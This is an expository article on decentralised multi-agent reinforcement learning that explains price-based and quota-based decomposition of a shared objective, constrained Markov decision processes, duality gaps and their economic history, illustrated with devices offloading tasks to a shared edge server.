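# Decentralised multi-agent learning with little communication: splitting a shared objective into one constrained problem per agent

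## The problem and the concepts it needs

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the cooperative form, they share one goal for the whole system, such as short delays across a network. A single controller could in principle choose every agent's action, but it would need current information from all of them at every step, and the number of possible combinations of their actions, called joint actions, grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty devices with three actions each have about 3.5 billion joint actions.

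Decomposition avoids a single controller by giving each agent its own problem. The agent does as well as it can locally, subject to either a limit on what it takes from the others or a penalty for taking it. The system adjusts these limits or penalties from time to time. Economists and operations researchers developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s for organisations dividing scarce resources, and later researchers applied it to agents that learn.

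### A shared server

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) studies a group of battery-powered devices with one server nearby. At every step, a device can wait, process its data itself, or send the task to the server (offloading). A device's situation consists of its battery charge and the number of steps since it last finished processing any data. The server slows down as more devices use it at once.

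Fox and colleagues write the goal as a total cost to minimise. Turned into a reward to maximise, device $i$ receives

$$r_i = u_i - \mathbb{1}[a_i = \text{offload}]\; d(n),$$

where $u_i$ covers everything local to the device, $n$ is the number of devices offloading at that step, and $d$ is the congestion penalty. A lone user pays no penalty, so $d(1)=0$, and the penalty grows with every further user. Fox and colleagues also assume that offloading pays whenever nobody else is doing it.

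For example, suppose that sending a task to an idle server is worth 6 more than the alternatives, and that each extra user lowers every user's gain by 1. With $n$ users, each gains $7-n$ and the total gain is $n(7-n)$, which peaks at 12 with three or four users. But a fifth device would gain 2 by joining, so it joins. This lowers the gain of the four devices already there by 1 each, so the total falls by 2. A sixth device joins for a gain of 1, and the total falls to 6, half of the maximum. A seventh would gain nothing by joining. Each device has calculated its own gain correctly, but its reward leaves out the delay it causes the others.

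Learning does not solve this problem. An *independent learner* is an agent that learns from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Offloading benefits such a device when few others are doing it, but the same is true for every other device. In simulations by Fox and colleagues, independent learners quickly settled into overusing the server. More generally, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that agents maximising individual rewards may not produce an efficient collective outcome.

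Rewarding every device with the group's total closes the gap in incentives, but each device must then find out the total. In practice, an agent usually sees only part of the reward and needs messages to learn the rest, as Xiong and Singh (2026) stress in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints*. The total is also a poor guide to any one device's contribution, because it depends on what all the others did at the same time.

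### One device: policies, shares of time and a price

The standard model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$ (for the device, its battery level and the age of its data) and takes an *action* $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the next state $s'$ occurs with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action based on what it observes. *Reinforcement learning* improves the policy using the states and rewards the agent encounters, without needing to know $P$ beforehand.

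A policy earns rewards over a long time, and there are two common ways of adding them up. The *average reward* is the mean per step over an ever longer run. The *discounted reward* gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1; with $\gamma=0.95$, a reward twenty steps off counts for about a third of the same reward now. Multiplying the discounted sum by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a weighted average per step, which makes the two measures easy to compare:

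$$V(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Q-learning, one of the simplest learning methods, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted sum of rewards that follows each action in each state. After every step it nudges the estimate towards what just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size. For one agent in a fixed environment that it fully observes, the estimates converge under mild conditions. An independent learner applies the same formula to its own data, and the formula has no place for the other agents. As they learn, the reward that follows the same action in the same state drifts, so the learner averages over behaviour that no longer exists. Convergence is then no longer certain, and which assumptions would restore it remains an open question,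 according to Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Limits on behaviour are easier to handle with a different description of a policy. Its *occupation measure* $\nu^\pi(s,a)$ is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, or, in the words of *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the "weighted long-run proportion of time". In the discounted case,

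$$\nu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

Both reward and resource use are linear in these shares: $V(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu^\pi(s,a)$, and the fraction of time the device offloads is the sum of $\nu^\pi(s,\text{offload})$ over all states. Mixtures cause no trouble either. If one policy offloads 30% of the time and another 10%, some third policy has exactly the halfway shares and offloads 20% of the time. (It is not, in general, the policy that averages the two sets of action probabilities state by state, because the two policies visit the states at different rates.)

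A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds a limit. Let $c(s,a)$ be the amount of shared resource an action uses, which for the device is 1 when it offloads and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be its *quota*. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le q.$$

A quota of 0.2 lets the device offload a fifth of the time, weighted by the discount, at moments of its own choosing. In terms of $\nu$, both the objective and the limit are linear, and so a linear program solves the CMDP when the transition probabilities are known. Learners more often use the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a charge $\lambda\ge 0$ for each unit of resource:

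$$L(\pi,\lambda) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]+\lambda q.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary decision process whose reward is reduced by $\lambda$ each time the device offloads, so $\lambda$ works as a *price* on offloading. A *primal-dual method* alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, raising it if use exceeds the quota and lowering it, though never below zero, if use falls short. At the optimum, $\lambda$ equals the marginal value of the resource, $\lambda^*=\partial V^*/\partial q$, and is zero if the quota does not bind.

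*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the price can be checked by hand. A factory makes up to three units a day. With dirty energy a unit costs 2 and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide; with clean energy it costs 5 and emits half a ton. A budget of 31.35 tons (a discounted sum) cuts the best attainable return from 273.0 to 186.4, and the corresponding price is 1.20 per ton. At that price a dirty unit costs $2+3\times1.20=5.60$ and a clean one $5+0.5\times1.20=5.60$. The costs are equal, and the best policy randomises between the two in one of the factory's states. Because the correct price leaves the factory indifferent, the price alone does not determine how much it emits. A Q-learning agent in the same example raised its price to 1.40, mostly kept to one choice per state, and emitted 28.4 tons on average. This was under budget, but its return of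 178.4 was below the best attainable 186.4.

For a single agent, replacing the limits with multipliers $\lambda$ does not, in principle, change the optimal value. The *duality gap* is the difference between the optimal value of the dual problem, $\min_\lambda\max_\pi L$, and the best value that a policy within the limits can achieve. *Strong duality* means that this gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues (2019) proved strong duality for a single constrained learner in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limits.

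### Several devices: three kinds of coupling

A group of agents has a joint policy, which gives the probability of each combination of actions. Agents that cannot confer while acting are restricted to a *product policy*, under which they randomise independently of one another given what they observe:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_N\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^N \pi_i(a_i\mid s_i).$$

This restriction can worsen the best achievable result. Suppose two devices must each offload half the time, the server can take one task per step, and nothing the devices observe helps them to take turns. If both could see the same coin toss, one would offload on heads and the other on tails, and they would never collide. With separate coins, they collide a quarter of the time and leave the server idle another quarter. The policy "the first device always offloads, the second never does" and its reverse are both product policies,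 but an even mixture of the two is not. Mixing policies is therefore no longer harmless, as it was for one agent, because the mixture may be a policy that the restriction rules out.

Whether this matters depends on the *coupling*, meaning any way in which one agent's behaviour affects another's reward, state or permitted behaviour.

**Coupling through a shared limit.** Imagine that the server never slows down, but its operator allows only $C$ offloaded tasks per step on average. Each device's reward depends on its own state and action, and so does its next state; dynamics of this sort are *separable*. The Lagrangian for the whole group is then

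$$\sum_{i=1}^N (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_i-\lambda c_i)\Big]+\lambda C,$$

a sum with one term per device. Given the price, each device maximises its own term and needs to know nothing about the others. Collisions do no harm, since only averages count, and every quantity is linear in the devices' separate occupation measures. The exact results for prices belong to this case. They weaken if the limit has to hold at every single step, because a price controls average use and an average can hide a crowded moment. They may also fail if the agents affect one another in some further way. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) treats a team whose global constraints are built from local costs, and it warns that the duality gap in cooperative problems can be non-zero.

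**Coupling through rewards.** In the congested-server example of Fox and colleagues, one device's offloading does not affect any other device's battery or data, so the dynamics are separable, but the penalty $d(n)$ depends on the number $n$ of devices offloading at the same moment. Splitting the problem requires replacing the actual number of other users with a forecast, most simply the average. Suppose two other devices each offload independently with probability one half, so that on average one of them is on the server. If the penalty is linear, $d(n)=n-1$, the expected penalty for a third device that offloads is 1, as the average predicts. If it is $d(n)=(n-1)^2$, the expected penalty is 1.5, but the average still predicts 1. A guarantee based on average use is therefore exact for a linear penalty and approximate for a curved one. Even with a linear penalty, the group's total penalty multiplies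 one device's use by another's, so a search for the best quotas may stop at a division that is only locally best.

**Coupling through state transitions.** If the server has a queue, tasks sent at this step delay everyone at later steps, so each device's future depends on the actions of all. The team then has a single occupation measure, which no device controls alone. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a general model of this kind, in which rewards, costs and the next state may all depend on the joint action. They show that requiring a product policy adds quadratic equations to the otherwise linear problem. The set of attainable occupation measures is then not convex, for the reason the two coins illustrate, and strong duality can fail. A method may therefore find the optimal Lagrange multipliers and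 still not find policies that achieve the corresponding dual value.

### What "limited communication" can mean

Two methods described as needing little communication may have little in common, so it helps to ask first when the communication happens. Amato sorts methods by what they assume during training, when policies are still changing, and during execution, when the agents use those policies. Under centralised training and execution, every action can depend on every agent's information. Under *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the most common arrangement, the training program can use all the agents' information, but each agent then acts on its own. Typically, a "critic" estimates the value of joint actions from the global state, the training program uses these estimates to improve the agents' policies, and the critic is discarded at deployment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*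 (2026) describes this arrangement as a design principle that many algorithms share.

For the server, that would mean training all the devices together in a simulator and then sending them the finished policies. This works if a good simulator exists and conditions in the field resemble it. Devices that must learn in the field have no joint training phase, and Amato lists decentralised training and execution as their only option. The independent learner is the simplest version. Decomposition methods often add a few coordinating messages, which agents exchange while learning locally.

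Those messages can be scarce in several senses.

- *None while acting.* The agents may exchange anything in training and nothing afterwards.
- *Only with neighbours.* Radio range is the usual cause. Repeated rounds of messages can carry information further, as *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) points out, but each round takes time.
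- *Only rarely.* In the model of Xiong and Singh, rewards and other agents' actions sit in a shared store that agents can open only in occasional communication rounds. Between rounds they update their policies from old data. Other schemes drop the timetable and send a message only when some condition calls for it; *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these event-triggered.
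- *Only a few numbers.* The channel is narrow, so agents cannot send whole observations or policies. The devices of Fox and colleagues share single numbers, their limits, and do so infrequently.
- *Lossy.* Messages arrive late, garbled or not at all. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) argues that this is the more common condition in practice, although much of the research concerns narrow channels.

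Prices and quotas suit some of these conditions better than others. A price is one number, so a narrow channel hardly limits its use. Infrequent contact is a bigger problem, because the price then reflects how busy the server was some time ago. If devices can reach only their neighbours, no device can observe total use, so they have to estimate it by passing figures to each other and averaging them. Lost messages can leave two devices acting on different prices for the same server.

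Three questions therefore distinguish one decomposition from another. Does each agent optimise its own reward under a quota, its own reward minus a price, or an objective that already includes an estimate of the harm to others? Who sets the quotas or prices, and from which messages? How far can the result fall short of the joint optimum? The last question needs a stated benchmark, because a central controller may achieve more than any product policy can. Some guarantees also fall short of the best product policy. Xiong and Singh aim for an *agent-wise local optimum*, a joint policy that no agent can improve noticeably by changing its own part alone. For example, suppose two devices must use the same radio channel to work together, and both have settled on the slower of two channels. This is an agent-wise local optimum because neither device gains by switching alone.

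## Prices and quotas for a single decision, 1950s to 1990s

The simplest version of the problem has no states and no learning. Each of $N$ agents makes one choice, the number of units $x_i$ of a shared resource to use, and this choice is worth $v_i(x_i)$ to the group. Only agent $i$ knows $v_i$. The group wants

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_N}\;\sum_{i=1}^N v_i(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^N x_i\le C.$$

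Only the capacity $C$ links the agents. A coordinator can charge for the resource and let each agent decide how much to use, or it can give each agent a quota and have it report the value of one more unit. Optimisation textbooks call the price method *dual decomposition* and the quota method *primal decomposition*.

### The two update rules

Under the price method, the coordinator broadcasts a price $\lambda$, and agent $i$ replies with the amount $x_i$ that maximises $v_i(x_i)-\lambda x_i$. The coordinator then adjusts the price as in a primal-dual method, in proportion to the excess demand:

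$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\Big(\sum_i x_i-C\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Under the quota method, the coordinator sends each agent a limit $q_i$, with the limits adding up to $C$. The agent does as well as it can within its limit and replies with its marginal value $\mu_i$, the gain per unit from a slightly larger quota. The coordinator shifts quota towards the agents with above-average marginal values:

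$$q_i\leftarrow q_i+\alpha(\mu_i-\bar\mu),$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average reply. Boyd, in *Decomposition Methods*, gives both rules for two agents, and Palomar (2020), in *Alternative Decompositions for Distributed Maximization of Network Utility*, extends them to many. If the quota rule would push some quota below zero, the coordinator has to correct the others too, and Palomar points out that this correction needs a central step.

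Suppose two agents value $x$ units of the resource at $10x-x^2$ and $6x-x^2$, and there are 4 units. Their marginal values are $10-2x$ and $6-2x$, so at price $\lambda$ they ask for $(10-\lambda)/2$ and $(6-\lambda)/2$ units. The total is $8-\lambda$, which equals 4 when the price is 4. The agents then take 3 units and 1 unit, for a total value of $21+5=26$. Equal quotas of 2 units give only $16+8=24$, because the first agent's marginal value is then 6 and the second's is only 2.

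The table shows both methods approaching this answer, with a step size of ½ for the price and ¼ for the quotas.

| Round | Price | Units demanded | Upper bound on the best total | Quotas | Total value under the quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 34 | 2 and 2 | 24 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 28 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 | 26.5 | 2.75 and 1.25 | 25.88 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 + 1.25 = 4.5 | 26.13 | 2.875 and 1.125 | 25.97 |

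In every round shown, the agents' demands under the price method exceed the 4 units available, whereas the quotas never do. If the coordinator has to stop early, it can use the quotas directly but must first adjust the demands to fit. One way to do this, which Boyd describes for data networks, is to divide each flow by the highest ratio of demand to capacity on its route. In round 2, this reduces the demands from 3.5 and 1.5 to 2.8 and 1.2, which are worth 25.92.

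In return, every price gives an upper bound on the best total, namely $\sum_i\max_{x_i}[v_i(x_i)-\lambda x_i]+\lambda C$. A coordinator that runs both methods can therefore bound the optimum between 25.97 and 26.13 after round 3.

The step size also matters. With a step of 2 instead of ½, the price in this example ends up alternating between 2 and 6 forever.

In each round of the price method, the coordinator sends one number to all $N$ agents and gets $N$ numbers back. It needs only their sum, so if it can measure the total load directly, as a server can, the agents need not reply. In the quota method, the coordinator sends a separate number to each agent and gets $N$ back. For twenty devices, the price method takes 21 numbers per round, or 1 if the server measures its own load, and the quota method takes 40. With several shared resources, these counts are multiplied by the number of resources.

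### From economic planning to data networks

The price rule comes from economics. In the nineteenth century, Léon Walras described a market in which prices rise for goods in excess demand and fall for goods in excess supply, a process he called *tâtonnement* (groping). Arrow and Hurwicz (1951), in *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, studied the mathematical counterpart, an early primal-dual method in which the choices and the multipliers both move in small steps. Their interest was practical, and *Studies in Resource Allocation Processes*, a later volume they edited, concerns how to coordinate units within a large organisation. Uzawa (1960), in *Market Mechanisms and Mathematical Programming*, credits Paul Samuelson with first studying the competitive mechanism for linear programs, and Arrow and Hurwicz with extending it to concave ones.

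Operations researchers had a different motive, since their linear programs had become too large for their computers. *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) traces decomposition in optimisation to Dantzig and Wolfe (1960). In the Dantzig-Wolfe method, the coordinator keeps all the agents' earlier replies instead of reacting only to the latest ones. It solves a small linear program to find the best mixture of those replies within the limit, and the multipliers of that program become the next prices. This requires more computation by the coordinator than a simple price step.

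Quotas suited the planned economies of eastern Europe. Kornai and Liptak (1965), in *Two-Level Planning*, had a centre divide resources among sectors that solve their own problems independently, and looked for the division that maximises the sum of the sectors' best yields. Weitzman (1970), in *Iterative Multilevel Planning with Production Targets*, modelled the bargaining over such plans. The centre first sets targets from an optimistic estimate of what each firm can produce. A firm that cannot meet its target replies with the closest one it can meet and prices describing its trade-offs at that point. The centre then rules out the impossible targets and sets new ones. Unlike the quotas in the table, these targets may be infeasible until the last round, so the plan is not usable if the exchange stops early.

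In the 1990s researchers applied the same mathematics to the internet, where millions of senders share links and no coordinator could know what each transmission is worth. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed two families of algorithms, one for each form of the problem. In the first, senders adjust their rates in response to congestion signals. In the second, the network computes explicit rates from shadow prices (multipliers for link capacity). They proved that both are stable around a *proportionally fair* optimum, meaning that if the network moved to any other feasible allocation, the percentage changes in the senders' rates would sum to zero or less. In Kelly's formulation, each sender chooses how much to pay and the network divides capacity accordingly. On a single link, the shares are proportional to the payments. The two agents above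 would offer 12 and 4 and receive 3 units and 1 unit, each paying 4 per unit.

In Low and Lapsley's *Optimization Flow Control—I* (1999), senders instead choose their own rates in response to the network's prices. Each link adjusts its price by the excess-demand rule, and a sender needs only the sum of the prices along its route. Low and Lapsley proved that the rates converge to the optimum even if links and senders act at different times on old information, as long as the gaps between updates are bounded and the step size is small enough. Longer routes and more heavily shared links require smaller steps. The basic scheme needs explicit messages about rates and prices, which the internet of the time could not carry. In follow-up work, links estimated the rates from local observations and sent their prices back by setting or not setting a single bit in passing packets.

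### Which instrument errs less

If the coordinator knows everything, prices and quotas can produce the same result, as a price of 4 and quotas of 3 and 1 do in the example. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which does better when the coordinator must commit to a price or a quota before it knows the agents' circumstances. His model has a producer with uncertain costs, but it applies directly to an agent using a shared resource.

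Let the agent's marginal value be $a+\varepsilon-bx$, where $\varepsilon$ is a shock with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ that only the agent observes. Let the marginal harm to everybody else rise by $h$ with each unit used. A quota fixes the agent's use whatever $\varepsilon$ turns out to be. Under a price, the agent uses $\varepsilon/b$ more than planned when the shock is positive and correspondingly less when it is negative. Responding in this way is worth $\sigma^2/2b$ on average, but the swings impose an expected cost of $h\sigma^2/2b^2$ on the others. The expected advantage of the price is the difference:

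$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2}{2b^2}\,(b-h).$$

So the price is better if the agent's marginal value falls more steeply than the marginal harm rises, and the quota is better in the opposite case. With $b=2$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the price is better by 0.125 if $h=1$ and worse by 0.5 if $h=6$. At a hard capacity limit, harm rises almost vertically, which strongly favours a quota. Weitzman's example is a specialised ball bearing that a large organisation makes for itself: a small shortage idles everything down the production line, while a surplus sits in storage.

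Suppose $n$ similar agents have independent shocks and together respond to a price as strongly as the single agent did. Their swings partly cancel, so $h$ in the formula becomes $h/n$. With $b=2$ and $h=6$, prices and quotas do equally well with three agents, and prices do better with four or more. A price also directs the resource to whichever agents turn out to need it most, which fixed quotas cannot do. But if one event raises every agent's demand at once, nothing cancels and the formula for a single agent applies again. For this reason, price control is poorly suited to a group of devices that all wake up at the same hour.

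In a hybrid scheme, agents receive quotas and may trade them. In the earlier example, the first agent would buy one unit from the second, leaving them with 3 and 1 units and total use unchanged. However, *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are imperfect substitutes.

Weitzman called the argument that prices need fewer messages "a pretty thin reed". The total traffic depends on the number of rounds as well as how many numbers are sent in each, and nobody knows in advance how many small adjustments a price will need. This is a fair objection to the count of 21 against 40 above, but it has less force when the coordinator can only broadcast or can measure the load without asking.

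He also distinguished finding a plan from carrying one out. Demands above capacity do no harm if the rounds in the table are only an exchange of proposals, but if the agents act on each price as it arrives, the server is overloaded in all four rounds.

### When no price gives the right answer

In the examples so far, each extra unit is worth less to an agent than the one before. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that part of the price method survives without this assumption. Let $f(x)$ be the total value of a joint choice $x$ and $g(x)$ the resource it uses. If $x^\circ$ maximises $f(x)-\lambda g(x)$ for some $\lambda\ge0$, then any alternative $x$ that uses no more than $x^\circ$ satisfies

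$$f(x)\le f(x^\circ)-\lambda\big(g(x^\circ)-g(x)\big)\le f(x^\circ).$$

At any given price, the agents' choices make the best possible use of the amount they take. Everett called the method "fail-safe" for this reason, but noted that it may find no solution. The theorem does not establish whether any price makes the agents take exactly the amount available.

Suppose there are 3 units to share between two identical agents, and each agent gains 5 if it gets at least 2 units and nothing otherwise. Only one agent can have 2 units, so the best total gain is 5. At any price below 2.5 per unit, both agents ask for 2 units, which is one more in total than is available. At any price above 2.5, both ask for none. At exactly 2.5, each is indifferent between 2 units and none, and the coordinator has not told them which one should take the 2 units. At price $\lambda$, the upper bound on the total gain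 is $2\max(0,\,5-2\lambda)+3\lambda$, which is lowest at $\lambda=2.5$, where it equals 7.5. The duality gap is therefore 2.5, half of the best total the agents can achieve.

Quotas can fail here too. If each agent starts with 1.5 units, the total value is zero. A slightly larger quota would not help either agent, so both report a marginal value of zero and the coordinator leaves the quotas unchanged.

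An early reply to Everett, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, raised a similar objection about problems in which only the objective is nonconvex. The problem at each price is easy to solve, but there is no apparent way to combine the answers into a reasonable solution of the original problem.

The 7.5 becomes attainable if the limit only has to hold on average. If each agent takes 2 units with probability ¾, average use is 3 units and the average gain is 7.5, but more than half the time both agents take 2 units and use 4 in total. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, used a linear program to choose Everett's multipliers, much as Dantzig and Wolfe did. They observed that, for a finite set of choices, this program solves a version of the original problem in which choices are randomised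 and the limit applies to expected resource use. They added that if randomising is acceptable, one should have formulated the problem that way in the first place. It is often unacceptable for a single decision, since a truck with room for three crates cannot carry four today and two tomorrow. Decisions repeated over time often do allow it, and both constrained Markov decision processes and Whittle's 1988 relaxation for groups of such processes rely on it.

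The price rule produces a similar average by itself. Below 2.5, demand exceeds capacity by 1 and the price rises by $\alpha$; above 2.5, demand falls short by 3 and the price drops by $3\alpha$. The price therefore keeps crossing 2.5, and in the long run the agents buy in three rounds out of four, again averaging 3 units and a gain of 7.5. Nesterov and Shikhman similarly prove that in a market where prices follow excess supply, the historical average of consumption clears the market, even though consumption in a given round may not. In the worst case, the number of price updates needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed, so an answer ten times as accurate can take a hundred times as many messages.

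### When the split is exact, and why numbers help

Brooks and Geoffrion also state when the gap disappears. The set of possible choices must be convex, meaning that any point between two allowed choices is also allowed. The value must be concave and the resource use convex. The constraints must also meet one of several mild technical conditions, most commonly that some choice stays strictly within the limits. The two-unit agents violate concavity because their first unit is worth nothing and their second is worth 5.

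Prices can fail when there is no strictly feasible choice. Suppose an agent gains $x$ from an activity that uses $x^2$ units of a resource, and none of the resource is available. The agent must choose $x=0$, but at any positive price $\lambda$ it would choose $x=1/(2\lambda)$, which shrinks as the coordinator raises the price but never reaches zero.

Even when all these conditions hold, an agent with a linear value function can be indifferent between amounts at the right price, as the factory was between dirty and clean energy. Boyd and colleagues note that strictly convex costs (strictly concave values, when maximising) remove this difficulty, and that adding a small curved term to each agent's problem often works well in practice.

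When agents' choices are lumpy, having many agents makes up for much of the missing concavity. With ten of the two-unit agents and 15 units, seven agents can have their 2 units, for a total value of 35, while the bound from prices is 37.5. With 102 agents and 153 units, 76 agents can have theirs, and the totals are 380 and 382.5. The gap is still 2.5, but it has fallen from 7% of the bound to 0.7%. One agent can use only 0 or 2 units, but a hundred together can use any even number up to 200, so the steps are tiny relative to the total. Aubin and Ekeland proved a general result of this kind in 1976. For a fixed number of shared limits, their bound on the gap depends on how far the individual agents' problems are from concave, not on the number of agents. As the total value grows with the number of agents, the relative gap shrinks towards zero.

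A small gap means that a good allocation exists, but identical agents still cannot find it from the price alone. A hundred copies of the same agent all buy at 2.49 and all refuse at 2.51. Differences between agents solve this problem. If their gains are spread evenly between 4 and 6 instead of all being 5, only the three quarters that gain more than 4.5 buy at a price of 2.25, and total use matches capacity almost exactly. Randomised tie-breaking can replace these differences, but total use then exceeds the limit in some rounds.

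### Compressed messages between neighbours

If no coordinator can reach everybody, agents may still be able to exchange short messages with their neighbours. *Decentralized Multi-Task Stochastic Optimization With Compressed Communications* (Singh, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studies a network in which each agent learns about its own cost function from random samples, and each pair of neighbours has a joint constraint, such as a limit on how far apart their decisions may be. Each decision is a list of numbers, which may be too long to send in full over the link at every step.

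Each agent in the algorithm keeps an approximate copy of its own decision and of each neighbour's. At each step, the agent compares its true decision with the copy that its neighbours hold and sends them a compressed version of the difference, for example only the few largest entries. The agent and its neighbours then update their copies of its decision in the same way. Whatever the compression leaves out remains in the difference, so a later message can include it. The agents also keep a price for each pairwise constraint and adjust it using the copies, so they never have to send prices.

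After $T$ steps with convex costs, the expected shortfall from the optimum is at most of order $T^{-1/2}$ and the expected constraint violation at most of order $T^{-1/4}$. Both rates match those of the uncompressed method, whereas an earlier scheme with a fixed number of bits per message left a permanent error. The violations may still shrink very slowly, since reducing their bound tenfold takes ten thousand times as many steps, compared with a hundred times as many for the shortfall. Neighbours also exchange a message at every step, so the method suits a low-bandwidth channel much better than one that is available only occasionally.

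## Extending the split to decisions over time, from 1988

Averaging closed the duality gap for the two-unit agents. When decisions repeat, agents can average over time, and one price can split the group's problem exactly, but only if the limit applies to average use. A server with a fixed number of slots has to respect its limit at every step, so the price gives only an upper bound and a plan that still has to be adjusted to meet the limit.

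### One agent: why the gap is zero

In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), Altman solves a CMDP as a linear program whose unknowns are the shares of time $\nu(s,a)$. The program maximises $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)$ subject to the quota, $\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)\le q$, and to one balance equation for every state $s'$:

$$\gamma\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\;+\;(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s')\;=\;\sum_{a'}\nu(s',a'),$$

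where $\mu_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The equation makes the time spent in a state match the flow into it, from the start or from other states. Every non-negative solution is the occupation measure of some policy, namely

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')},$$

so a search over shares covers all the policies that matter.

The duality gap is zero because $V^*(q)$, the best reward under quota $q$, is concave in $q$. For example, averaging the shares of the best policies for quotas of 0.1 and 0.3 gives a policy that uses at most 0.2 and earns the average of their rewards, so $V^*(0.2)$ is at least that average. Concavity means that at any quota above the smallest feasible one, some straight line touches the curve from above. The slope of that line is the optimal price $\lambda^*$. At this price, no other level of use gives a higher reward minus $\lambda^*$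 times use than $q$ does, so the dual value equals $V^*(q)$. In the previous section's example, where two agents each needed 2 units, no such line existed at a capacity of 3 units. The best total rose in steps as capacity grew, and the lowest line above the steps passed 2.5 above the value at 3 units.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* extends the concavity argument to continuous states and actions and to arbitrary distributions over actions, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits. Practical learners use a neural network with finitely many parameters, which can only approximate such distributions. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, the resulting occupation measures differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.95$, this bound is $20\varepsilon$,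 which a rich enough network can still make as small as desired. The duality result does not guarantee that training finds the best network for each setting of the Lagrange multipliers.

### Many agents: separate blocks and one linking row

Now take $N$ devices with separable dynamics, rewards that add up, and a limit $C$ on their average total use. Give each device its own shares $\nu_i$ and its own balance equations, and solve

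$$\max_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_N}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{s,a} r_i(s,a)\,\nu_i(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}\sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,\nu_i(s,a)\le C.$$

The balance equations form one block per device, and only the limit links the blocks. With 20 devices, each with ten states and three actions, this program has 600 variables. A program over joint states and joint actions would have $30^{20}$, about $3.5\times10^{29}$.

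The small program appears to leave something out. A central controller could make the first device's action depend on the second device's battery, or have the two take turns, and no variable in the program describes such behaviour. But under any joint policy, the next state of device $i$ satisfies

$$\Pr(s_i^{t+1}=s')=\sum_{s,a}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,\Pr(s_i^t=s,\;a_i^t=a),$$

whatever information went into the choice of action. The device's own shares therefore satisfy its own balance equations. Total reward and total use depend only on these shares, because both are sums over devices. If each device now turns its shares into a local policy with the formula above and acts independently of the others, both totals stay the same. Local policies thus achieve everything that a fully informed controller could achieve under the average limit, and the restriction to product policies costs nothing.

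A Lagrange multiplier on the linking row splits the program into $N$ separate problems, and linear programming duality guarantees that the right multiplier leaves the optimal value unchanged. The algorithm in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* uses this split, but each agent makes only one small policy improvement between multiplier updates instead of fully solving its problem. If the agents start with independent local policies, their policies stay independent and local, and the computation grows linearly with the number of agents.

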